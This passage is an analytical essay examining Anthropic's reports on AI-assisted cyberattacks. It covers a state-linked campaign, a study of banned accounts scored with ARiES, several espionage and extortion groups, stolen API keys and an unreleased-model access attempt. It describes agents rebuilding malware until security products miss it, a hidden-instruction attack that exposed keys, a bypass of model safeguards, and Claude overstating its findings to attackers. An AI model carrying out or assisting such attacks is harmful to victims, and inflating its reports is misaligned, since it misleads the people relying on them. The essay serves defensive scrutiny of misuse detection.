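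Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. The sharing may well have protected some likely targets, but it did not help outside researchers who wanted to check Anthropic's account.

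Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about the missing indicators and argued that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. If he is right about the techniques, the missing indicators probably harmed defenders less than the critics suggested. The indicators would still have helped an organisation find out which group had attacked it.

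Few people disputed that the techniques were old. Anthropic itself had said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones. People disagreed about whether using familiar techniques faster and against more targets matters much. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that many researchers compared AI to decades-old hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which are useful but did not make attacks much more severe. It also asked whether the group would have succeeded more often with conventional methods.

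Anthropic says Claude let the group's operators do far more work. Graham gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and Klein gave a similar figure. These are informed guesses about uplift, since nobody ran the same campaign without Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that attackers gained speed and scale, but she was less sure that this was enough to make them choose language models over other kinds of automation, given the models' limitations.

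Critics also doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. His scepticism is understandable, but the attackers had put far more work into their framework than most users do. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework and a publicly available version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's general claim is therefore plausible, though the percentage is hard to interpret.

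The company's post described the operation as a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein was more modest, telling CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and still needed a human operator. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described it in the headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better.

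Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. A tester would need much the same material to rebuild the attack on a cyber range, although publishing all of it could help other attackers.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has commercial and political interests in how people see its models. But it also disclosed in the report that a hostile group had got past its safeguards, and readers cannot judge whether the account is accurate from Anthropic's motives alone.

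The attribution to China was thinly supported at first. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Saade found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted the world to notice. Graham thought the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

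Klein explained some of the reasoning in November. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. In December, Graham gave a similar explanation under oath, citing the group's choice of targets, its working hours, including lunch breaks, and the sophisticated network it used to hide its origin. Working hours are easy to fake, and several governments might be interested in the same targets. The infrastructure is probably the best evidence, but Anthropic has not published enough of it for outsiders to judge.

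If Anthropic is right about the attackers, Claude helped a well-resourced group with enough expertise to build a complex framework and check the results. The GTG-1002 case is therefore weak evidence of uplift for less experienced groups, which Anthropic warned could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale.

Anthropic has since become more open about technical evidence. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes indicators of compromise but no broader figures on how much misuse the company is detecting.

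## Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign such as GTG-1002 cannot show how common its methods are. In June 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some of the results, based on 11 months of data, also appeared in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

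### How accounts entered the data

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence team. It banned other accounts in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the tactics and techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

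An observation seems to mean that one account used one technique, regardless of how many times. Accounts average just under 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so few observations are probably repeats. The data therefore would not distinguish an account that stole one password from one that stole a thousand.

The requirement for detail probably skews the sample towards longer and more elaborate misuse, because an account that Anthropic bans after two messages leaves much less to map than one that runs an agent for weeks. The study's percentages therefore may not hold for all banned accounts, let alone all attackers. Guru and colleagues also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one group can have several accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

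### The ARiES risk score

Each account received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) between 0 and 100. Guru and colleagues calculate it by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of malicious intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, and attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
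| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, based on safety-classifier scores and investigators' judgment |

Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and the tools they use. Direct programmatic access (the API) and agentic coding tools such as Claude Code score highest among interfaces because they can automate actions. The total score places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

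Traditional equations for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. That makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of the three fails. But Anthropic wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and multiplication would hide some that investigators would want to see early. In one of its examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that could spread from machine to machine. If this user scored, say, 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, the product would be 0 but the sum would be 50. In another example, an attacker clearly means harm and has built working malware, but has no known victim.

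Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the ARiES score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. In ARiES, vulnerability means what the model can contribute, not a weakness in the target as it usually does in the traditional equation, and no part of the score measures the target's defences. The impact part can also include harm that never happened, so an attacker who failed against every target could outscore one who broke into a small firm. ARiES therefore cannot supply the success rate missing from the GTG-1002 report, and it does not measure uplift either.

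### What the accounts used Claude for

The most common technique was malware development, for which 560 accounts (67.3 percent) used Claude. The category is broad: Anthropic's examples include code that injects itself into other programs, but also automated account management and ways to defeat browser fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise visitors. Some of that would be as useful to a fraudster running fake accounts as to someone breaking into a network.

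Attackers behind 84.4 percent of the accounts also wanted help with staying hidden, using techniques that ATT&CK then classed as defence evasion. In 64.7 percent of accounts, they wanted help with obfuscating files or code, and in about 55 percent, with interfering with security tools.

Far fewer accounts used Claude for work inside a victim's network. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7 percent of all observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use models to prepare and much less to adapt to a live network. This is plausible, but if Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still writing malware, the record ends before any later stages. Work done without Claude is also missing, as it was for GTG-1002. The 6.5 percent is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of people behind these accounts who did this kind of work.

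The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other activity was as strong a marker of high risk. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest of the sample to use Claude for techniques such as credential dumping (copying stored passwords from a machine) and web shells (small programs for controlling a hacked server through the web). Part of this link may result from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say that these activities carry the highest risk weight.

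### Why skill and breadth predicted little

The risk score correlated only weakly with technical skill and the number of techniques used, two of the measures security teams have traditionally used to judge attackers. Skill is itself part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before measuring its correlation with the rest, which was 0.28. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the full score. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). Removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the rest.

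Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary, adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI can do highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

That would produce weak correlations, but so would more ordinary explanations. Claude's grades for skill are estimates, and errors in a measurement usually weaken its correlation with anything else. For example, an expert who delegates the whole job in a few short prompts might get a low grade. The sample also leaves out unsuccessful novices who did too little for Anthropic to ban them or describe them in detail. This narrows the range of both skill and risk, which tends to lower the correlation. And the study has no comparable group of attackers from before these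 models existed, so it cannot show that skill used to predict risk better.

Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, yet the risk profiles of people who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools were statistically indistinguishable. This is surprising because the score gives extra points for using the API and coding tools, which should have produced a gap almost automatically. Either those points are too few to matter or the chat users made up the difference on other parts of the score.

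GTG-1002 is the study's main example of why counting techniques is not enough. It scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, counts similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's framework, which let Claude choose and carry out a chain of steps with little human input. They also say a human directed the final download of stolen data, which the November report had left unclear.

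Anthropic is probably right that orchestration made the group unusual. But ARiES has no separate component for orchestration, and a score of 100 requires full marks on all three parts, including intent and consequences. A skilled, state-backed group that broke into government systems would have scored very high even with a much less autonomous framework.

### The missing ATT&CK categories

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, including those from GTG-1002, but the way that group connected its actions did not. ATT&CK divides an intrusion into separate acts, and its entry for using a stolen password applies whether a person typed the password after an hour's thought or an agent tried it within a second. Orchestration concerns how one act leads to the next and who or what chooses it. Two intrusions can therefore have identical lists of techniques even if a person ran one and a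 model ran most of the other.

The catalogue already had an entry for attackers' use of AI. *T1588.007*, as reproduced on the security firm Positive Technologies' site, covers obtaining access to generative AI tools for tasks such as reconnaissance and writing basic scripts or phishing messages in various languages. An investigator could apply the entry both to someone who asked a chatbot for one script and to GTG-1002.

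Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would apply across the existing tactics and record when an agent selects targets, makes decisions or links techniques. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. A separate project, Attack Flow, provides some of the groundwork. MITRE's centre for threat-informed defence (CTID) describes it as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. A flow can show that one step followed another, but investigators would still need evidence of whether a person or a model chose the next step.

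Since the study, MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK has added techniques that focus on AI or use it, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the catalogue, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. Both involve feeding instructions to an AI system to make it misbehave, which is different from an agent running an intrusion. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention an entry for autonomous orchestration.

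Anyone repeating the study would also have to redo some of the mapping, because MITRE has since split the study's largest category, defence evasion, in two. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that Stealth now covers hiding from security tools while they keep running, and Defense Impairment covers disrupting them.

### Whether higher-risk use really increased

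The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. But Anthropic can score only the attackers it catches, so a change in which attackers it catches could produce the same rise.

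Suppose, for example, that there are 500 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones (medium risk or above) in each half of the year. Suppose also that Anthropic gets better at detecting the higher-risk attackers, while its detection of low-risk ones stays the same.

| Hypothetical figures | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers | 500 | 500 |
| Share of them detected | 40% | 40% |
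| Low-risk attackers found | 200 | 200 |
| Higher-risk attackers | 500 | 500 |
| Share of them detected | 20% | 51% |
| Higher-risk attackers found | 100 | 255 |
| **Higher-risk share of those found** | **33%** | **56%** |

The observed share rises exactly as it did in the study, although half of all attackers were higher-risk throughout.

It is possible to work out how large an improvement in detection this explanation needs. Odds are easier to use here than percentages. The odds are the number of higher-risk accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones, and they follow a simple rule:

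observed odds = true odds × (detection rate for higher-risk attackers ÷ detection rate for low-risk attackers)

In Anthropic's data, the observed odds rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of roughly 2.5. Detection could explain the entire rise only if Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk attackers, relative to low-risk ones, in about six months. That would be a big improvement, but not an absurd one from a low base. A smaller improvement would explain part of the rise. If detection of higher-risk attackers in the example had risen only from 20 to 30 percent, their true share would have had to grow from 50 to about 63 percent to produce the same figures.

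Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic's shorter summary omits this caveat, and Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) also gives the two percentages without it.

Detection probably did change, because Anthropic improved its detection tools in response to GTG-1002 during the second half of the study. Those tools would be most likely to find high-scoring accounts. Later, after a breach of Mexican government systems in which attackers used Claude, Anthropic said its latest model included better misuse detection, according to VentureBeat. An outside firm, Gambit Security, had uncovered that breach.

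Guru and colleagues cite changes in what the accounts were doing as evidence of a real change. Use of Claude for account discovery, which means listing the accounts on a system, rose 8.9 percent between the two halves, and automated exfiltration rose 6.2 percent. Phishing fell 8.6 percent, and the development of tools and other capabilities fell 12 percent. These figures are consistent with a move towards work inside networks, but also with the detection explanation, because getting better at noticing attackers inside networks would add more of their techniques to the data.

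These changes are small compared with the rise of nearly 23 percentage points in the higher tiers. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the study describes the most common techniques and their frequency as largely stable. The mismatch may be due to where the line between low and medium risk falls. The typical account was below it in the first half and above it in the second, so many accounts must have scores close to it. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, raising the average by about 0.6 standard deviations could produce the whole rise.

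The scoring may also have contributed. ARiES gives points for what the model can do, so the same request could score higher if the attacker sent it to a more capable version of Claude. The danger would then have grown without any change in the attackers' behaviour or any improvement in detection.

Defenders have faced this problem outside AI. In a talk listed in the programme for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference on the catalogue, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years. He attributes the impression of constant change partly to "the vagaries of visibility". AI could be an exception, and the trend Anthropic describes may well be real, but its size is unknown. A rising share of a selected sample also cannot support the study's further claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

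### What data would settle it

The most useful figure would be the detection rate for each risk tier in each half of the year. Anthropic can't calculate this from bans alone, because it doesn't know whom it missed, but it could estimate it from cases it learned of in other ways. Suppose victims and outside investigators reported 50 higher-risk accounts in each half. If Anthropic's own systems had already flagged 10 in the first half and 25 in the second, the detection rate probably rose from around 20 to around 50 percent. If they had flagged 10 in each half, the rise in the observed share would be much harder to attribute to better detection. The estimate would be rough, since attackers whom victims notice may also be easier for Anthropic to detect.

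Anthropic could also run its newest detectors on any logs it still holds from the first half. The more higher-risk accounts they found that the older detectors had missed, the more of the rise would be due to better detection rather than a real trend. As a further check, staff could use test accounts to imitate low-risk and higher-risk attackers, in the same proportions each month and without warning the investigators, and record how many were caught.

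A fair comparison also requires scoring both halves with the same version of the classifiers and of the Claude model that grades skill. If Anthropic published the three parts of the score separately, readers could tell whether a rise came from the attackers' intent and skill, the model's contribution or the consequences. Publishing the total number of bans in each half would also let outsiders see how the selection of well-documented cases had affected the sample.

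### Changes to Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic says the findings have influenced how it detects and blocks misuse. It has updated its classifiers to find the highest-risk actors and expanded another set of detectors, which it calls probes, to cover behaviour associated with high ARiES scores. It is also developing ways to detect patterns that ATT&CK does not describe well, such as an agent carrying out many steps on its own or deciding where to go next inside a network.

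Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests for help with ransomware development and mass data theft. It routes riskier requests that could come from either attackers or defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, so that security professionals can continue their work. Guru and colleagues also mention Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic examines the hacking ability of its most capable model before offering it more widely. They do not report changing a capability threshold because of their findings.

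The new safeguards will complicate any repeat of the study. Detectors aimed at behaviour that scores high on ARiES should catch more high-scoring accounts, which would raise their share of the next sample even if attackers behaved as before. Blocking requests in real time could lower that share, because an attacker stopped at the malware stage leaves no record of lateral movement.

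## State-linked and criminal intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report

The study of 832 banned accounts shows which techniques attackers wanted from Claude, but little about what they achieved with it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat-intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has more detail on results. Its cyber section describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, often with the number of targets, the data the attackers stole and some indication of which work they left to the model.

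Anthropic warns that the cases are not typical of misuse. It chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and doesn't say how many cases it found in total, so the four groups below could be among the worst of a few dozen or of many thousands. It names the model families that attackers used (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) but not the versions, and it doesn't say which family was used in which case. These attacks, like GTG-1002's, are therefore hard to compare with pre-release scores.

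David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. Martin quotes his warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone gives them an incentive or requires them to.

### Espionage linked to Russia (GTG-20006)

GTG-20006 spied on governments, diplomats and defence organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. One operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage.

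Outsiders had little beyond Anthropic's word for who was behind GTG-1002, but Microsoft (2026) also investigated this group. In July, it analysed part of the same activity, a campaign that used hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers, and attributed it to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard because the phishing methods and choice of victims resembled the group's earlier operations. It also observed the attackers using AI to support "a significant portion" of the work. Microsoft had examined the malware and the affected networks, so its agreement lends some support to Anthropic's attribution. But it thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so the two attributions are not fully independent.

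The group used AI at every stage. AI gathered information on targets, set up phishing websites and emails, and watched for people who fell for them. Under the operators' direction, it also ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through networks. It then sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The most unusual part of GTG-20006's operation was its use of agents to keep its malware hidden. Security products recognise known malware by its features, so once defenders have identified a tool, its owner normally has to spend time changing or replacing it. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When one did, they altered and rebuilt the malware, then checked again. The operators had designed the agents to repeat this until no product detected it.

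Anthropic concludes that the burden of each new detection now falls back on defenders, although it says only that capable attackers can outpace them "at least in theory". It does not report how many rebuilt versions there were, how long each took or how many went undetected on a victim's computer. The argument applies mainly to detection based on a tool's fixed features, because a rebuilt tool that copies thousands of emails overnight may still be detected by that behavior.

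People chose each target and refined the agents' written instructions. Some work between those decisions ran unattended, including scheduled jobs that renewed the group's stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets, including some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates this by saying the campaign "hit" them. The count is also loose, because the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

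The confirmed thefts involve fewer organisations. According to Anthropic, the group took mail from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office, and exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic doesn't say whether any organisation is counted twice. If none is, the group breached at least 14. The group also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design.

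### Chinese-speaking operators (GTG-10007)

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive cyber operations. Some of what the group collected was in line with what Anthropic calls state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not say that the state directed, paid or sponsored the group. CyberScoop reports that the undergraduates ran the search for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says only that they were among the operators.

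The choice of victims makes a state role harder to judge. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions, yet Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. Breaking into domestic companies fits practice or profit at least as well as foreign espionage, though it doesn't rule out work for the state. But Anthropic also says the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. An automated workflow may have taken those records without what Anthropic would call hands-on work, but Anthropic doesn't explain this.

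The group's main project was an ongoing search for new vulnerabilities. Agents reverse-engineered the software of security products and network equipment, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies. The agents kept notes between sessions, and the search could continue while the operators were away.

Work on one major security product uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. A workflow aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days (flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed) in a single month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, and Claude had overstated its findings to GTG-1002. The group developed working exploits for several families of equipment and tried to use them against government organisations, but Anthropic reports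 no success in those attempts.

The operators built the workflows, read the output and took part in the intrusions. They stole hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. They also reached a retailer's production systems and showed that they could alter them. This counts as potential harm unless they actually altered the systems.

### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014)

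ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Each cluster had its own tools and methods, although Anthropic believes they were all part of one operation. The figures for GTG-50014 therefore combine attacks by different people and do not describe a single campaign.

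Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The search ran on ten rented servers with an existing scanning tool, so its scale is weak evidence of what AI added.

AI seems to have mattered more once the attackers were inside a victim's systems. Operators gave the AI a general goal, such as using a credential or retrieving data from a group of targets. The AI explored the system, wrote and ran scripts, and kept trying until it had finished. The operators may often not have understood the victim's systems, but they made the commercial decisions themselves, such as whom to extort and what to sell.

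One attacker used a single stolen developer token, a credential that lets software act on a user's behalf, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into an online software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work.

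The token figure comes to about one set a minute, which an ordinary script could manage, and the figure also depends on how many tokens the company had stored. The three-hour takeover is better evidence of speed because the attacker had to work out what was possible in an unfamiliar system, though a skilled person with a powerful token might also be quick.

The most serious confirmed theft was from a technology provider. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also attacked a software supplier and stole data from thousands of its customers. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers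 in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say it verified this claim.

### One hacktivist with 42 targets (GTG-50029)

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of them.

Within one session, Claude helped the hacktivist develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. Other agents carried out reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from several AI models. The hacktivist chose the political targets and decided what to do with the data.

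Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. The range is presumably wide because the evidence is incomplete. The data included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

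The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, and published it on the dark web. Anyone who found it could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. The exposure is therefore confirmed, though Anthropic gives no evidence of what users did with the names. At a media outlet, the hacktivist collected technical details from thousands of readers' browsers while looking for the editors' logins. Anthropic does not say whether the hacktivist obtained them.

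The report contains much stronger evidence that AI increases what each attacker can do than that it lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. Anthropic takes cases like the hacktivist's as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This person attacked many organisations and built a substantial piece of software in a short time, but Anthropic doesn't say what they could do before using Claude. Someone who builds a custom scanning tool and manages several agents may already have been a capable programmer. The other three groups aren't better examples of novices, since they were probable state spies, people with some security training and suspected members of an established criminal network.

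### Attacks run on stolen keys

For a month, the hacktivist ran the campaign's use of Claude entirely on stolen API keys. An API key identifies a customer when its software sends requests to a model, so anyone who copies the key can send requests in that customer's name and at its expense. The hacktivist found keys that organisations had accidentally left in public software packages, then rotated among them so that the campaign's requests mixed with those of the real owners.

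The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys during their intrusions. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. According to Anthropic, thieves benefit because they can resell the keys, someone else pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner.

The cover that stolen keys give attackers may be the biggest problem for anyone monitoring misuse. A customer's normal traffic can make the attacker's requests harder to notice. One attacker with ten keys may also look like ten unrelated accounts, which makes counts of banned accounts harder to interpret. Blocking a stolen key cuts off an innocent customer too, at least until the customer replaces it.

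Criminals trade in stolen Claude credentials. Anthropic describes a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole the customers' real Claude credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

Another Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, targeted AI companies. It hid instructions in material that one company's automated evaluation system processed, causing the system to expose keys for models from several developers. Over about four days, the actor tried similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies. It tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the actor never breached its own systems and that the keys came from customers. Limits on who may use a model therefore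 depend on approved customers protecting their keys.

### Autonomy is not the same as harm

Anthropic reports that attacks are becoming more autonomous, but that the people behind them still make the decisions that matter most to them, especially choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to profit from the results. It also treats autonomy as separate from severity, since several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step.

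GTG-10007 used 13 agents to collect material on a schedule without human involvement. Much of what the agents downloaded was public, such as US military contract postings, so the most autonomous part of the operation did little direct harm. GTG-20006's operators made each targeting decision themselves, but the group still took a national authority's identity records.

Autonomy changes which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $20,000, which makes it worth $1,000 on average. If the operator's time costs $2,000, the attack loses money on average. If agents cut that cost to $200, it becomes profitable. Anthropic expects this to encourage more attacks on previously marginal targets, with less human attention to each. The forecast is plausible, but the four cases cannot confirm it, because Anthropic selected them for being notable,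 and routine attacks on small victims would be unlikely to appear among them.

Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The hacktivist found a new WordPress flaw, but finding unknown flaws in websites is an old kind of attack. Some groups also took their agent frameworks from the public internet, so they did not have to build their own, as GTG-1002 had.

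### No misuse found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which are much better at hacking than its older models. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved users, while Fable is for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model.

The introduction to the September report says that none of the misuse cases involved these models, except one in which someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another. This could refer only to the cases that Anthropic chose to publish. The cyber section says more broadly that Anthropic found no malicious activity on these models. Even this broader finding has several possible explanations.

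Fable 5's safeguards may have worked. Its classifiers block requests that look like harmful hacking, and Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic says that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed them. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also says that probably no model can be made impossible to bypass.

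The safeguards could also have moved misuse to another model without stopping it. Fortune (2026) reported at the June launch that the less powerful Opus 4.8 would answer most of the blocked requests. An attacker might therefore start with Fable but get help from Opus, and Anthropic doesn't say which model it would then count as misused. If it counted Opus, the case would not appear as misuse of Fable, even though the attacker had used it.

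Restricted access is a simpler explanation for the finding of no malicious activity with Mythos. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, so few people had the chance to misuse it. But the restriction may not have been complete. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, continuously since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If the account is right, people outside the approved list could reach the model, although this does not contradict the finding.

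Fable had also been available for at most 66 days of the roughly nine-month reporting period. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The hacktivist's spring campaign was probably over before Fable came out. GTG-20006 had more opportunity to use it, since its hotel campaign was still ongoing at the end of July, according to Microsoft. But attackers with a working system built around Opus may have seen little reason to change it within a few weeks. Anthropic might also not yet have uncovered an attack that began in August, because investigations take time.

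The remaining possibility is that Anthropic missed some misuse of its models. The classifiers that block harmful requests can also alert Anthropic to them, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers also avoids one of the main ways of being noticed. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, but a stolen key could make those patterns harder to see.

These explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic has not published the number of known attackers who tried Fable and gave up after repeated blocks, which would help distinguish between them. A high number would be evidence that the safeguards worked, while a low one would suggest that few attackers had tried.

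### What a finding of zero is worth

How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice an attack. If it has the same chance of catching each campaign, and catching one does not affect its chance of catching another, the calculation is simple:

chance that all campaigns go unseen = (1 − chance of catching each one)^(number of campaigns)

If each of three campaigns has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the chance of missing all three is 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). That chance changes quickly with the detection rate and the number of campaigns.

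| Chance of catching each campaign | One campaign, unseen | Three campaigns, all unseen | Ten campaigns, all unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | Below 0.001% |

Finding no cases is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse, unless detection is very poor, but much weaker evidence against one or two careful attackers. If a model is unusually good at hacking, that many may be enough to cause serious harm.

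The probability that three campaigns took place depends on both the 12.5 percent chance of missing all three and how likely they seemed beforehand. Suppose a reader initially thought zero and three campaigns were equally likely, with no other possibilities. With a 50 percent detection rate, finding none should lower the probability of three from 50 percent to about 11 percent (0.125 ÷ 1.125). With a 20 percent rate, it should fall only to about 34 percent. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for any of its models, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

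The table may also be too optimistic, because attackers copy one another. If three groups used the same method to get past the classifiers, Anthropic might catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, if every group depends on one method and that method has a 50 percent chance of escaping notice, Anthropic would miss all three 50 percent of the time.

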